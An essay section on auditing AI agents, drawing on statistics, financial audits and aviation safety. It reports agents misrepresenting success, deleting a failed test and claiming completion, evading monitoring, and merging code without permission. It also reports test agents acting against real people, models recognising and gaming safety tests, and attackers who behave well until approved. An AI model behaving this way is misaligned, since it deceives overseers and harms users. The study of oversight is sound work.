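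### What 300 successful trials leave open

Even a narrow claim about behaviour is hard to establish by testing. Suppose an auditor gives an agent 300 independent tasks and it completes all of them without a failure. If the agent fails at a rate p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the auditor can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

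(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The agent's failure rate may be far below 1%, but 300 trials are too few to show it. At a million actions a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 daily failures.

For larger numbers of trials, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring it down to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to be independent and resemble real work, so 300 variations on one furniture order would prove much less. Medical researchers use the same approximation when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects, and an agent's auditor should ask the same about failures.

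Aviation engineers faced this limit long ago. The usual target for an airliner is no more than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of such software, even if it is designed to tolerate faults.

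An auditor also wants to know about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that is also used to estimate how likely a naturalist is to find a new species. If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 sessions with an agent, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 12 in 1,000.

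That simple estimate becomes misleading if a developer keeps checking it and stops testing at a lucky moment. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer looks. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than limits based on the older estimate. An auditor with the same records could check a developer's claim by repeating the calculation. But the method counts every new kind of failure equally, whether the agent misnames a file or deletes a database.

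### Private sessions and changing agents

A fault found in a certificate on Monday will still be there on Friday, but an agent may have changed by then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A three-month audit of Fable 5 that began in June would have ended after Fable 5.1 came out.

One product name can also cover two models. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) disclosed this and reported that it happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. But test results for Fable 5 alone would not describe every answer its users received.

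Version logs and attestation would deal with much of this. Privacy is a harder problem, because most logs of agents' actions couldn't be made public.

Outsiders can still study sessions that users agree to share. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public collection and from the laboratory Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Some merged code into a project's main version without permission.

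People who share their sessions may not be typical users, so these rates may not hold for a particular vendor's customers. But researchers obtained the rates without asking any vendor for its records, much as Hurst used certificate logs to measure a whole industry. Because sessions, unlike certificates, are private, this monitoring relies on samples instead of a complete public list.

### Actions that nobody can undo

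When Chrome rejects a certificate, the visitor can't open the page but can try again later. An agent that deletes a folder or sends a confidential file to the wrong person may do lasting harm before anyone looks at its log.

Bad certificates can do lasting harm too, as they did to Gmail users in Iran. But a browser finishes its checks before the visitor types a password. Spending limits and human approval should likewise come before an agent acts. These precautions slow the agent down, so they make most sense for the few actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

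Irreversible actions also make agents harder to test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that screens customer-service agents before release. It ran 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. Any tool that could change something returned an invented reply, so the tests could not show what the agent would have done to real accounts.

Testing an AI agent with real access carries risks that examining a certificate does not. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. By October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment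 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Few vendors to switch to

Browsers removed Symantec slowly, even though its customers could get equivalent certificates elsewhere. Replacing a leading AI model is harder, because a company that has built an agent on Claude would have to rewrite instructions, reconnect tools and repeat its tests to move to GPT, and the new agent would make different mistakes.

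This kind of dependence weakens any threat to refuse a vendor, no matter who makes the threat, but it may be manageable. A refusal can be limited to one version or one use, such as payments above a certain sum, so that customers can keep the agent for everything else. Substitutes are also improving. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. That result may not carry over to buying chairs or answering patients, and an open model could have safety problems of its own.

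### Models that recognise a test

A certificate contains the same data whether or not an auditor is looking at it, but a model responds to its input and may behave differently if that input reveals a test. For instance, the input may describe a fictional company that has only one employee and a password file that is implausibly easy to find.

Current models are good at noticing when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone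 from almost no sign of this ability to nearly the American level within a few months.

The developers' own system cards from 2026 also record signs that models recognise tests, and these signs appear far more often in tests than in ordinary conversations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

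Recognising a test doesn't always lead to better behaviour. The evidence points in several directions:

- In one test environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.
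- In simulated robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. *SayDo* (2026) nevertheless finds no systematic effect. In one episode the model wrote that the right answer might be to refuse, guessed that the test wanted the task done, and went ahead.
- At OpenAI, six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

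A test can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the auditor may not know which. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

The most promising response is to build the test from real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used how often it misbehaved to forecast its behaviour after release. They then compared the forecast with the misbehaviour they measured in real use. In the simulated conversations, the model showed signs of suspecting a test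 about as rarely as it did in real use.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For kinds of misbehaviour that became noticeably more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But across all categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming nothing would change. The worst forecast was for a trick called calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and a real rate of 35.2. The main study also covered single replies in ChatGPT, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps with tools whose responses are hard to reproduce.

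A forecast of this kind is still a better claim than "we tested the model thoroughly", because events can prove it wrong. OpenAI both made the forecasts and measured the results, so customers would need an auditor with access to the conversations to repeat the work. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on public collections of chats were weaker but still informative, so outsiders could attempt a rough version without OpenAI's help.

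No test before release can rule out an agent that behaves perfectly until it is approved. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for an attacker who leaves a system alone during the assessment and interferes afterwards. A stricter test doesn't help, because there is no interference to detect during the assessment. In simulations where robots had to keep their distance from each other, the attacker caused a violation in 34 of 36 episodes after approval.

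When a monitor kept checking after approval and could permanently withdraw that approval, violations by an attacker who knew the monitor's rules fell from 12 to about 4 in every 24 tasks, but the system also completed fewer tasks. Browser makers likewise keep watching certificate authorities after admitting them, and can remove them.

### Financial auditing

Certificates can't serve as a model for verifying some claims, mostly those about a vendor's conduct, such as which tests it ran, and about how its agents behave over millions of actions. Financial auditing is a better model for the claims about conduct. An auditor compares a company's books with records that other people keep, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices, though this doesn't prove that the company is well run. An AI auditor could similarly compare a vendor's list of incidents with customers' complaints and disputed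 payments.

In 2002, for example, internal auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom found that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated its profits. They took the evidence to the board's audit committee, and WorldCom had to admit the fraud. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed it. The internal auditors succeeded because they had access to the accounting system and could report to the committee without going through the executives responsible.

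Wirecard, a German payments company, is the corresponding failure in financial auditing. Its auditor, EY, approved its accounts for years. In June 2020, EY refused to sign them because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion existed in bank accounts in the Philippines, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. The decisive check was asking the banks. An auditor who accepts an AI vendor's own summary of its agents' incidents would repeat the mistake that kept Wirecard in business.

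Omissions are also easier to detect in accounting than in AI audits. Accountants count everything in money and the books have to balance, so a missing sum creates a discrepancy, whereas a missing safety test may not.

### Aviation safety

Aviation is the better model for overseeing how agents behave in use, because it has long dealt with failures too rare for testing to find. Regulators examine an aircraft's design as well as its test flights. Independent investigators study each serious accident, and airlines and pilots report near misses. If a fault turns up in one aircraft, regulators can order repairs to every aircraft of that type.

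In the late 1990s, the American government and the airline industry began to study accidents together and agree on ways to prevent them. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by about four-fifths between 1998 and 2008, though newer aircraft and other improvements also contributed.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the same system can fail. The American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. A faulty reading from a single sensor could cause a program on the aircraft to push its nose down repeatedly, and Boeing had not told pilots about the program. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second.

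US regulators kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, even though Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. So regulators can refuse a product from one of very few suppliers if the danger is plain enough and the law lets them, though in this case it took two crashes to make the danger plain.

Aircraft are easier to supervise than agents in other respects. An airliner's design changes slowly, and the manufacturer needs approval for each important change. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. Few people try to make an airliner fail, but anyone can hide instructions for an agent in a web page. A crash is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, whereas a break-in by an agent can stay hidden from its victim for months, as the Medicare breach did.
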